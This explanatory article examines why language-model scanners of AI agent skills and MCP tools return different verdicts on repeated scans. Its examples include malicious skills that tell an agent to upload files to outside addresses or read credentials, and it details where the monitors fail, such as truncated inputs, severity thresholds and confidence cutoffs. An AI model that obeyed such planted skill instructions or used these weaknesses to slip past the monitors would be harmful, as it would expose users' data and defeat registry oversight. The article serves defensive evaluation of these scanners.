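# Inconsistent and changing verdicts from language-model scanners of agent tools

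## How does a language-model scanner decide whether an agent tool passes?

Language-model scanners of agent tools check add-ons for AI agents before other people install them. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks by reading files, running commands and calling online services. "Agent tool" here means any third-party add-on that extends what an agent can do. Registries list and distribute these tools, much as an app store does for phone apps. Many registries run a scanner on each submission, and many scanners pass the submission to a language model (here the reviewing model) with instructions to look for signs of malice. The same submission does not always get the same verdict.

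Most agent tools are either skills or tools served over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs. A skill is a folder that an agent loads for a particular task. It contains an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. An MCP tool reaches the agent as a short entry with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts, as the sample input for Cisco's *MCP Scanner* (2025) shows.

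Both forms give the model text written by a stranger. When a skill seems useful for a task, the agent loads all of SKILL.md and follows it, using the agent's own access to files, accounts and commands. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP descriptions carry a similar risk, since agents may treat them as instructions. An attacker therefore doesn't need to include any malicious code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. Attacks of this general kind have already happened. Koc and colleagues describe an audit in which the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Koi later raised the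 count to 824 as the registry grew.

### One submission, step by step

In an invented skill called invoice-sync, the SKILL.md file tells the agent to read the invoices in a folder, run a short Python script that adds them up, and send the totals to the user's accounting service. The script reads the access key for that service from the computer's settings. The skill isn't malicious, but it reads a secret and sends data over the network, as a skill that steals credentials would.

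The scanner first collects the files, subject to size limits. Yang and colleagues traced 66 misses by Cisco's skill-scanner in which neither the rules nor the model reported the malicious content. In 39 of them, the scanner had left the instructions out of what it sent to the model because they were too long.

Fixed rules then run over the text and code. The README of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* lists 64 patterns, each with a severity: sending data to an external address is MEDIUM, for instance, and collecting keys and secrets is HIGH. Suppose that only the network rule fires on invoice-sync, which gives one MEDIUM finding. Run the rule again on the same file and it will fire again. (Rules that consult something outside the file are an exception. SkillSpector checks a skill's software dependencies against a live database of known vulnerabilities, so that result can change from one day to the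 next.)

Next the scanner builds a prompt containing its instructions to the reviewing model, the submitted files and usually a required answer format. Cisco's skill-scanner joins everything into a single prompt, while SkillSpector sends each file to three specialised model calls. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gives the model tools for opening and searching files, so the model's earlier output determines what it reads next. In each design the submission's author has written part of the prompt, so NVIDIA adds protections against skills that try to manipulate the analysis.

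The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token it could write. The program that runs the model converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature), so a lower temperature favours the highest-scoring token more strongly. Suppose the model has reached the severity field for invoice-sync, with a score of 2.0 for "MEDIUM", 1.6 for "HIGH" and far lower scores for all other tokens. At temperature 1 it writes MEDIUM about 60% of the time and HIGH about 40%. At temperature 0.5 the split is about 69% to 31%. At temperature zero the program skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, which is known as greedy choice, so the answer is MEDIUM as long as MEDIUM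 has the highest score.

Ordinary code then parses the model's answer to extract the findings, their severities and sometimes a confidence value. A scan that times out or exceeds the model's input limit returns an error instead of a verdict, which happened to a handful of skills in the tests by Yang and colleagues. If the parsing works, the scanner combines the model's findings with those of the rules, applies its threshold and issues a verdict.

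The effect of a verdict depends on the registry. OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, shows users one of four labels after an audit: Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. Review and Warn are advice, and a user can read the findings and install anyway. The registry blocks any version that a scan rates as malicious, and according to OpenClaw, the publisher can then download the stored scan results and fix the listing. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), a published result from April 2026, shows readers the verdict "suspicious", medium confidence, the name of the model (gpt-5-mini), a summary and some guidance. Any result short of a block counts as a pass here.

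### Four ways to turn findings into a verdict

Yang and colleagues took apart several scanners whose code is public, and four of them show how much depends on the last step.

Cisco's skill-scanner merges the findings of its rules with those of the model, keeps the higher severity where they overlap, and blocks a skill if any finding is rated HIGH or CRITICAL. The model can add a finding or raise its severity but cannot remove a rule's finding, so adding a model can only increase the number of benign skills blocked. Yang and colleagues measured a rise in the share of benign skills blocked from 12.0% to between 16.6% and 17.8%, depending on the model. The scanner's documentation also describes an optional extra model pass that filters out false positives, but the commands that Yang and colleagues list do not switch it on.

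SkillSpector first runs its rules and three model analysers. A second model pass then checks all the findings against the files and keeps only those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. The scanner adds up points for the remaining findings: 50 for each CRITICAL finding, 25 for HIGH, 10 for MEDIUM and 5 for LOW. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. On NVIDIA's scale, a score of up to 20 means SAFE, 21 to 50 means CAUTION, and 51 or more means DO NOT INSTALL, which Yang and colleagues count as a block.

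AI-Infra-Guard uses a model-driven agent that gathers context, audits the code against the behavior described in SKILL.md, and then reviews its candidate findings and drops those it classifies as false. The scanner subtracts a penalty from 100 for each remaining finding. Tencent's program outputs a score but no verdict, so the researchers set their own cut-off and treat a score of 60 or less as a block. One HIGH finding or two MEDIUM findings will lower the score enough for a block.

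skill-vetter has no arithmetic. It is itself a skill, a checklist that a coding agent reads and works through before filling in a report, and the agent writes the verdict into that report itself. The text of *Skill Vetter*, by the ClawHub user spclaudehome, leaves plenty of room for judgment, not all of it intended, one suspects. A skill that requests API keys appears under the signs that call for immediate rejection. Further down, the risk table puts credentials at the level that needs human approval, one step below "do not install". An agent that reads invoice-sync could follow either line. Yang and colleagues found that most of skill-vetter's misses came from this sort of latitude: in 151 of 177, the agent had identified the malicious content and then talked it down, often because the skill held instructions but no executable code.

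In the three scanners that use a threshold, changing a finding's grade can reverse the verdict, though the threshold is not always set at the same grade. The table applies their rules to a skill that contains a script, like invoice-sync.

| Findings that remain | skill-scanner | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MEDIUM | pass | 13 points, pass | pass |
| One HIGH | block | 32.5 points, pass | block |
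| Three MEDIUM | pass | 39 points, pass | block |
| Two MEDIUM, one HIGH | block | 58.5 points, block | block |

When invoice-sync has a single finding, regrading it from MEDIUM to HIGH makes skill-scanner and AI-Infra-Guard block the skill, but SkillSpector still passes it. With three findings, regrading one of them makes SkillSpector block it too. Without the 1.3 multiplier for the script, the last row would score 45 points and pass. SkillSpector can also reverse a verdict without any regrading. Two HIGH findings in a skill with a script score 65 points, which blocks it. If the review pass gives one of them a confidence of 0.59, SkillSpector drops that finding, the score falls to 32.5, and the skill passes.

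The SkillSpector figures are only illustrative, because the published point values do not reproduce the published sample reports. In one sample, from OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a program for running several scanners together, SkillSpector gives 31 points to a skill with a script, one HIGH finding and one MEDIUM. The plain sum would be 45.5. (That skill is a deliberately malicious test case that prints every environment variable on the machine. SkillSpector flagged the behaviour, rated it HIGH and still arrived at CAUTION.)

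These near-threshold cases are common. Across the three models that Yang and colleagues tried, skill-scanner missed malicious skills 200 times, and in 119 of those it had reported the malicious behaviour at too low a severity to block the skill. The same happened in 203 of SkillSpector's 454 misses, and in another 109 the rules alone would have blocked the skill but the model pass let it through. Raising all the severities would not solve the problem, because it would also block many benign skills. For example, one rule in skillscan-security, a scanner without a language model, reports undeclared network access in 48.3% of malicious skills but also in 29.3% of benign ones.

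### Which registries run which scanners

ClawHub runs SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard and its own rule engine, which uses no language model. SkillMD, a smaller registry in the survey by Yang and colleagues, runs skill-scanner, SkillSpector and its own rule-based check. The researchers found no scanner at SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, or at skills.rest. No registry in the survey deploys skill-vetter, but anyone can install it from ClawHub.

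The registry skills.sh relies on services from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket. All three companies run the analysis on their own servers, although Snyk publishes its client program. Outsiders can see little beyond the results. Socket's *aig-scanner* (2026), an audit page on skills.sh, shows the label "Warn", one MEDIUM alert, a confidence of 87%, a severity of 74% and a paragraph of explanation. Submitters cannot check how those percentages turn into a label, and Yang and colleagues had to leave all three services out of their study.

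On ClawHub, the scanners supply evidence and a further model call decides the verdict. According to OpenClaw, the ClawHub configuration in its ClawScan program matches what the registry runs in production. SkillSpector and a set of static rules run first, and then GPT-5.5 examines the skill and their reports under a fixed prompt and writes a structured verdict. OpenClaw's *Security audits* lists further inputs, including findings from AI-Infra-Guard, malware data from the service VirusTotal and context from the publisher. In a snapshot of 67,453 skills from May 2026, Koc and colleagues found that SkillSpector had raised an advisory on 48.7%, while the registry's final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills, or 0.3%. One skill that syncs meeting notes had the maximum SkillSpector score of 100 and a clean verdict. The block rules in the table above therefore show what each scanner recommends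 when run alone, but they do not predict what ClawHub will do with a submission.

There is much less evidence about scanners for MCP tools. Cisco's MCP scanner has the same general design, with pattern rules, a model as judge and a cloud service, which a user can run together or separately. But Yang and colleagues tested only skills, and a bare tool entry gives a model far less text to review than a folder of instructions and code, so the error rates they measured may not apply to MCP tools.

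### Counting the errors

To compare scanners, Yang and colleagues assembled 886 malicious and 591 benign skills and counted how many each scanner blocked. These are the counts with Qwen3.6, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. The rows exclude scans that ended in an error.

| Scanner | Malicious, blocked | Malicious, passed | Benign, blocked | Benign, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
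| skill-vetter | 822 | 62 | 37 | 552 |
| skill-scanner | 843 | 43 | 105 | 486 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 773 | 110 | 80 | 509 |
| SkillSpector | 608 | 277 | 41 | 548 |

Recall is the share of malicious submissions that the scanner blocks. For skill-vetter that is 822 out of 884, or 93.0%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign submissions that it blocks, here 37 out of 589, or 6.3%. Precision is the share of blocked submissions that are malicious, here 822 out of 859, or 95.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. For skill-vetter it is 0.943.

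F1 depends on how common malicious skills are in the test set, and they make up 60% of this one. If only 100 of 10,000 submissions were malicious, and skill-vetter kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would block 93 malicious skills and about 620 benign ones. Its F1 would fall to roughly 0.23.

The scanners' error rates reflect their decision rules. skill-scanner, whose model cannot overrule a rule, has the highest recall of the four (95.1%) and the highest false-positive rate (17.8%). SkillSpector, which lets a model discard findings, blocks only 7.0% of benign skills but misses almost a third of the malicious ones. The choice of reviewing model also matters. With GPT-5.4, SkillSpector's recall was 94.2% and its false-positive rate 22.2%. These figures come from a single run per model. When Yang and colleagues repeated the Qwen3.6 runs, the F1 scores mostly stayed close together,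 but many individual skills changed verdict.

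## How often does the same tool get a different verdict when it is scanned again?

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026. They scanned the skills from their accuracy tests three times with each of the same four scanners, keeping the settings unchanged. To limit costs, they used only one reviewing model, Qwen3.6. Each scanner ran at its default temperature or, if it didn't set one, at the default of the software running the model.

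The flip rate is the share of skills that did not get the same verdict in all three runs. For example, a skill that passes twice and fails once counts as a flip.

| Dataset | Skills | skill-scanner | skill-vetter | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild | 129 | 16.3% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 64.3% |
| MalSkillBench, wild | 167 | 2.4% | 10.2% | 42.2% | 31.9% |
| MalSkillBench, synthetic | 300 | 6.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
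| OASB | 161 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 34.8% | 11.2% |
| SkillBench-1650 | 300 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| SkillTrustBench | 300 | 4.3% | 5.4% | 20.5% | 22.1% |
| Skill-Inject | 120 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| All skills, weighted by dataset size | 1,477 | 5% | 9% | 27% | 25% |

The last row is calculated from the other seven. The malicious skills in the two wild datasets come from public registries, while the attacks in the other five datasets were built for testing.

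SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard gave mixed verdicts on about a quarter of all skills, and skill-scanner on about one in 20. Some of that gap probably comes from the decision rules. The model in skill-scanner can't overrule the scanner's fixed rules, so the 391 skills that the rules alone would block are blocked on every run. SkillSpector does let its model overrule rule findings.

The number of steps may matter too. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI-driven penetration testing, gives an upper bound on the probability that two scans match at every step. If a scan involves L random decisions, and each comes out the same way again with probability at most κ, the bound is κ^L, which is 37% for 100 decisions with κ at 0.99. But two scans can differ at many steps and still reach the same verdict. The number of steps also can't be the only factor, because skill-vetter processes more text per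 skill than SkillSpector (95,400 tokens against 73,200 with Qwen3.6) and flips its verdict a third as often.

Qwen3.6 normally writes out some reasoning before it answers, but Yang and colleagues turned this off for AI-Infra-Guard only, because a single audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds. This is also a flaw in the comparison between scanners, because the results don't show how much of AI-Infra-Guard's 25% is due to the change.

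All these rates are for scanners running alone. The experiment did not cover the further model call that decides ClawHub's published verdict. That call could remove some of the changes or introduce others.

### Why MalWild is the worst case

All four scanners have their highest flip rate on MalWild, by a wide margin for every scanner except SkillSpector. The team that collected MalWild had labelled all 157 of its skills malicious, but Yang and colleagues checked them by hand and could confirm only 95. They reclassified 34 as benign and left out the other 28, which were risky or suspicious without clear evidence of intent.

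Those 34 benign skills all looked suspicious enough that an earlier team of researchers called them malicious. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy on MalWild drops so sharply with certain reviewing models. The explanation plausibly extends to flips, since a model may return either verdict when there are strong reasons for both.

Benign skills can't account for all the flips by AI-Infra-Guard or SkillSpector, though. AI-Infra-Guard's flip rate of 64.3% means that it gave mixed verdicts on 83 of the 129 skills. Only 34 of the 129 are benign, so at least 49 of the 83 must be malicious, which is more than half of all the malicious skills. By the same subtraction, SkillSpector gave mixed verdicts on at least 40 malicious skills. For skill-scanner, which had only 21 flips, benign skills could account for all of them.

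The confirmed malicious skills in MalWild are also hard to detect. In the earlier single run, SkillSpector blocked 48% of them and AI-Infra-Guard blocked 73%. Each scanner did better on another dataset, with AI-Infra-Guard blocking 95% of the malicious skills in OASB and SkillSpector blocking 89% of those in SkillTrustBench. Attackers who publish on a real registry have good reason to make a skill look ordinary, and Yang and colleagues note that the malicious and benign skills in the wild datasets behave similarly. The lower rates on MalWild matter because a registry's scanner has to judge skills from real registries.

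### Why the overall scores barely moved

F1 scores alone do not reveal this inconsistency. AI-Infra-Guard's F1 on the wild part of MalSkillBench averaged 0.891 over three runs, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.011, yet it gave mixed verdicts on 31.9% of the skills in those runs. The standard deviation of F1 exceeded 0.02 in only five of the 28 combinations of scanner and dataset. Four of those involved SkillSpector, and the fifth was AI-Infra-Guard on MalWild, at 0.061.

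F1 depends on how many errors a scanner makes, not on which skills it gets wrong, so the score stays the same if the errors move from one skill to another. An invented example has six malicious skills, A to F, and four benign ones, W to Z.

| Run | Malicious skill passed | Benign skill blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | W | 0.83 |
| 2 | B | X | 0.83 |
| 3 | C | Y | 0.83 |

Each run blocks five malicious skills, misses one and blocks one benign skill, so F1 is 10/12 every time. But six of the ten skills get different verdicts across the three runs. If the scanner had missed malicious skill A and blocked benign skill W in every run, F1 would still have been 10/12, but the flip rate would have been zero.

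Recall varies even less between runs when the test set is larger, because random errors average out. Suppose a dataset has 150 malicious skills and the scanner has an independent 10% chance of missing each one on each run. It will miss an average of 15 per run, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so recall will usually stay within two or three percentage points of 90%. But about 27% of the skills will get mixed verdicts over three runs.

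F1 is a reasonable measure for choosing between scanners. But a publisher whose skill has just failed, or a user about to install one that has just passed, can learn very little from it about whether the next scan would give the same verdict.

### From flip rates to probabilities

The 27% comes from a short formula. Let p be a skill's pass probability, the chance that it passes a single scan under fixed settings. If the scans are independent, the skill passes all three with probability p³ and fails all three with probability (1 − p)³. In every other case the verdicts are mixed, so

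three-run flip rate = 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

The highest possible value is 75%, for a skill with p = 0.5. It is 27% for p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, and zero for a skill that always passes or always fails.

On average, two scans disagree at two thirds of the three-run flip rate, whether or not the scans are independent. Three scans make three pairs, and when the verdicts are mixed, one scan differs from the other two, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. For AI-Infra-Guard on MalWild, two thirds of 64.3% is about 43%. Across all 1,477 skills, two scans disagree about 18% of the time for SkillSpector, 17% for AI-Infra-Guard, 6% for skill-vetter and 3% for skill-scanner.

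AI-Infra-Guard's three-run flip rate of 64.3% is only slightly lower than random blocking would produce. Its recall and F1 in the single run imply that it blocked 79 of the 129 MalWild skills, or 61%. A program that blocked 61% of the skills at random, without reading them, would have a three-run flip rate of about 71%. The scanner was better than such a program at separating malicious skills from benign ones, since it blocked 69 of the 95 malicious skills and only 10 of the 34 benign ones.

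Three scans also miss some skills whose verdicts can change. No skill has more than a 75% chance of showing a change in three scans, so an average chance of 64.3% requires that at least roughly 86% of the skills be able to either pass or fail. Many of the 46 skills that got the same verdict three times probably did so by chance.

### Three runs, five runs and Cisco's own figure

More scans give a skill more chances to flip. Over n independent scans the flip rate is

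1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and it rises with n for any skill whose verdict isn't completely fixed.

| Pass probability | 2 scans | 3 scans | 5 scans | 10 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |

More runs give a verdict more chances to change, so a scanner with a flip rate of 14% over three runs could be as steady as one with 23% over five. Yang and colleagues, citing Cisco's documentation, report that the verdict of Cisco's skill-scanner changed for 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero.

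Comparing the 14% with the three-run figures requires a guess about how the instability is spread across skills. If every skill had the same chance of passing a scan, that chance would be about 0.97 (or 0.03), and the three-run flip rate would be 8.6%. If instead 15% of the skills had an even chance of passing each scan and the rest never changed, the three-run flip rate would be 11.2%. Any other mixture gives a value in between, as long as the scans are independent. So the 14% corresponds to roughly 9% to 11% over three runs, about double the 5% that skill-scanner showed in the experiment with Qwen3.6.

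Setting the temperature to zero probably did not make the scanner less consistent. Yang and colleagues do not state which skills or which model produced Cisco's number, and their own results for skill-scanner range from 1.2% to 16.3% depending on the dataset. A test set with more borderline skills would be enough to explain the difference. The 14% does show that a scanner can give mixed verdicts at temperature zero, for reasons related to how the model's arithmetic runs on shared hardware.

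Yang and colleagues cite a user's complaint (issue 334 on SkillSpector's public GitHub page) that the scanner calls its model analysers without any sampling controls, so nobody can reproduce the recommendation it publishes. Sampling controls are settings such as the temperature, or a seed, which makes a program repeat the same sequence of random draws. If the complaint is right, the service running the model determines how random its output is, and some of SkillSpector's 27% flip rate may come from a missing setting that would be easy to fix. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a fixed temperature, so it is unclear how much.

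### Are the scans really independent?

The n-scan formula assumes that scans are independent and have the same pass probability. A separate test suggests that this is too simple. Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter three times with a revised prompt and DeepSeek-V4 on 154 malicious skills from another benchmark. It missed an average of 65 skills per run, with a standard deviation of 22. If the scans had been independent, the standard deviation should have been about 6 at most. Something seems to have pushed many verdicts in the same run in the same direction, unless the failed scans, which the researchers left out, were very unevenly spread across runs.

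*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* reports a similar departure in a much larger test. It ran each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities, for 25,000 trials in all. The results varied more than a binomial model predicts, which assumes independent trials with a fixed probability of success. The study deliberately used vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary submissions.

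The two-thirds rule still holds in this case, because it depends only on counting pairs. Extrapolations from three scans to five or ten are less reliable. If scans made close together tend to share errors, a publisher who rescans a skill five times in an hour could see fewer flips than predicted, then get a different verdict the following week.

### Repeated scans in ordinary code review

Researchers have tested repeatability more often in a related task, in which a model reads ordinary software and lists its security flaws. The rates don't transfer directly, because the programmers aren't trying to fool anyone and the model usually doesn't give a pass or block verdict. But the scanners described above also begin with a list of findings, and this work shows in more detail which findings appear in some runs and not others.

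Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, tested five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications. Each configuration reviewed each application five times with the same prompt, for a total of 250 reviews. They compared the results with the 44 findings of Snyk Code, a conventional program that analyses code without a language model and gives the same output every time. They work for Snyk, which makes Snyk Code.

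The models repeated their findings much more consistently when the flaw was also on Snyk Code's list. Of 158 such findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings not on the list, 22 appeared in all five runs, 80 appeared in only one, and the rest appeared in two to four.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted. A model got credit for a finding on the list if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file or on the wrong line. For a finding outside the list to count as a repeat, the type, file and line all had to match, so the same complaint made twice about different lines would count as two one-off findings. Snyk (2026) acknowledges that other ways of matching findings would change the percentages. The counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models differed so much under the same rule. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort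 produced only five findings outside the list and repeated all of them at least once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 never came up again.

Here too, the overall scores did not show how much the findings changed between runs. Sonnet's F1 against the Snyk Code list had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points across its repeated runs, even though most of its extra findings appeared in only one of them.

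Stray findings like these matter for a skill scanner when they are severe enough to block a skill. Suppose the model reports a HIGH finding in one out of five scans of a benign skill and reports no other problems. Under skill-scanner's rule, one HIGH finding blocks the skill, so it passes 80% of scans, and three scans will give mixed verdicts 48% of the time.

A finding that appears every time can still be wrong. In one of the applications, a helper function printed a database query to the log and returned an empty list without using a database, but the models reported SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a database query) in all 25 reviews. In another application, all 25 reviews reported an SQL injection that wasn't on Snyk Code's list, and Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right. On that application, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort scored the same in all five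 runs and missed every listed flaw that let a user reach files outside the intended folder.

Other studies of code review have found similar instability. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that collects candidate flaws with fixed patterns and then has a language model judge each one. Ten identical runs on Pillow, a Python image library, produced 243 different findings in total, of which only 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in just one. The pattern stage gave the same matches each time, so the differences must have arisen in the language model stage. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeated its tests three times and found no model with fully consistent results, although Google's Gemini came close.

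*Mjolnir* (2026), a tool that looks for flaws in hardware security code, reported 25 distinct issues over five runs, 16 of which appeared in only one run each. This variation mostly helps bug hunters, because each extra run may find a real flaw. But a registry has to publish one verdict, so a finding that appears in only one of five runs is a problem whether or not the flaw is real.

### Tools served over MCP

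No one seems to have published how often repeated scans of the same MCP tool description give different verdicts. The closest work is *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), which examines whether an MCP tool's description matches what its code does. It found that the wording of the question affects a model's answer. Models trusted the description too much when asked to verify that the two were consistent, and made too much of suspicious details in the code when asked to find an inconsistency.

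That test changed the prompt, though, rather than repeating the same one. It does suggest that many MCP tools are close enough to the boundary between verdicts for a small change to alter the result, and skills that close to the boundary are the ones whose verdicts flip. For an MCP tool, the model reads only a bare tool entry, so there are fewer steps at which two scans could diverge, but the model also has less context for interpreting an ambiguous phrase. Verdicts on MCP tools could therefore be either more or less consistent than verdicts on skills.

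## Why do verdicts vary even at temperature zero, and can that be prevented?

Repeated scans disagree for two reasons. The reviewing model usually picks its words partly at random, and the computer running it doesn't always calculate the same scores for the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero deals only with the random picking.

### How the random draw changes a verdict

Suppose that the reviewing model has finished analysing a skill and has one word left to write, "safe" or "unsafe". If every other token has a negligible score, the chance of "safe" depends only on its lead over "unsafe", d, and on the temperature, T:

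P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)).

If "safe" has a lead of 2 over "unsafe" at temperature 1, the model outputs "safe" about 88% of the time and "unsafe" about 12%. Three scans of such a skill would give mixed verdicts almost a third of the time. With a lead of 0.02, the two verdicts are almost equally likely.

| Lead of "safe" | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
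| 2 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 51% | 55% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature quickly makes verdicts consistent for skills where one token has a clear lead. It has little effect on near ties until the temperature reaches zero, when the program picks the top-scoring token however small its lead. Even then, the verdict reverses if one of the scores shifts by slightly more than 0.02.

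If a scanner doesn't set the temperature, the model provider's default applies. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found this problem in aisev, an open-source program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a language model to grade the safety of other models. aisev set neither a temperature nor a seed for its grader, so the provider silently applied a temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the pass/fail boundary disagreed up to about 50% of the time, as often as coin tosses would. SkillSpector has the same flaw, if a complaint on its GitHub page is correct.

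### Temperature zero reduces flips but doesn't end them

Tamba tested setting the temperature to zero, using 690 calls to models from two providers. Verdicts changed less often, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict between runs, even with top_k set to 1, which limits the choice to the highest-scoring token. Tamba chose those seven items because they were borderline, so the result does not show how common such items are in ordinary use.

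*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models judging a broader set of 29 questions. When the temperature went from 1 to 0, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them it did so 50% of the time. The paper calculates a flip rate for each question, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the three-run rates for tool scanners. According to the summary of earlier tests in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

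Random sampling probably causes most verdict flips in scanners that run at a temperature near 1, though its share varies a lot between models. It was 79% for GPT-4o-mini and 43% for GPT-4.1-mini. Nobody has made the same comparison for a skill scanner, which usually writes far more text than a judge.

### Some newer models don't accept the setting

Tamba adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let the caller set a temperature. Some models from other developers have similar restrictions. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) required a temperature of at least 1. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rejected any request with the temperature at zero, so the researchers left the setting out.

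*Beyond Unit Tests* also suggests that scores are less consistent when a model doesn't accept temperature zero. It used OpenAI models to grade the programming homework of 23 students five times. The older gpt-4.1, which accepts temperature zero, gave 15 students the same score every time, while the newer gpt-5 did so for only three. Temperature may not explain the whole gap, since these are different models, and gpt-4.1 still changed its score for eight students. The widest range of scores for the same work was 6.5 points, from gpt-5-mini. This matters for tool scanning because gpt-5-mini is the model named in ClawHub's published scan result from April 2026. *Beyond Unit Tests* advises against using models of this kind for grading without extra stability checks and human review.

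### Why the same prompt gets different scores

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

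- Starting from the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100.4 again, which again rounds to 100.
- Starting with the small numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8. Then 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real hardware keeps more digits, but the effect is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the most detailed account of how this effect reaches a model's output. In one demonstration, they added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

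A language model computes each token's score through a long series of such sums, some with thousands of terms. Programs called kernels divide this work among the chip's many processing cores. To keep the cores busy, the server processes requests from different users together in batches. In a large batch, each core can take one request and add up its terms from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and then adds the partial totals. The terms are the same in both cases, but they are added in a different order, which changes the rounding.

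The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A publisher who submits invoice-sync at a quiet time and again at a busy one may therefore get slightly different scores from the same model for the same prompt. The batch size changes only the order of addition, and no text passes from one user's request to another's.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model producing text normally uses none of the kernels in which cores add to one running total in whatever order they finish. An older explanation for the variation was that this order can change from run to run. The lab's researchers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results matched to the last bit. A whole server also gives the same results when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't predict what other users will send.

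Because this variation comes from a change in the order of addition with batch size, a batch-invariant kernel, which keeps the same order for every batch size, will remove it. If the cause were instead the order in which parallel cores finish, a registry might have to give up parallel hardware to get repeatable scores.

Like batch size, the type of chip and the software version can change the result of the same calculation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities shift on several NVIDIA chips and on Huawei's Ascend 910, using four models small enough to run on a single chip. The shifts were similar for all the models and chips. They were large enough to matter when a token's probability was between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller when it was close to 0 or 1.

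### How one token changes the rest of the analysis

At temperature zero, a small shift in the scores affects the text only if it changes which token scores highest. That happens rarely, but a long answer has many tokens where it can happen. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking for 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

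The model reads what it has already written, so once one token differs, the input for the next token differs too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly the texts then diverge. They ran 350 requests through a Llama model one at a time, and again on a server receiving six requests a second. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but hardly any matched between the first difference and the second. This measure overstates the change in meaning, because a single extra word shifts the position of every token after it.

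In a scanner, the near tie that affects the verdict may occur well before the verdict itself. When the model describes invoice-sync, it might write that the script reads the access key, with the next word almost equally likely to be "to" (sign in to the accounting service) or "and" (sends data over the network). Both descriptions are accurate, but the first leads towards an ordinary explanation for the access and the second towards a finding about stolen credentials. By the time the model reaches the severity field, one rating may be clearly the most likely, but that rating may differ between runs.

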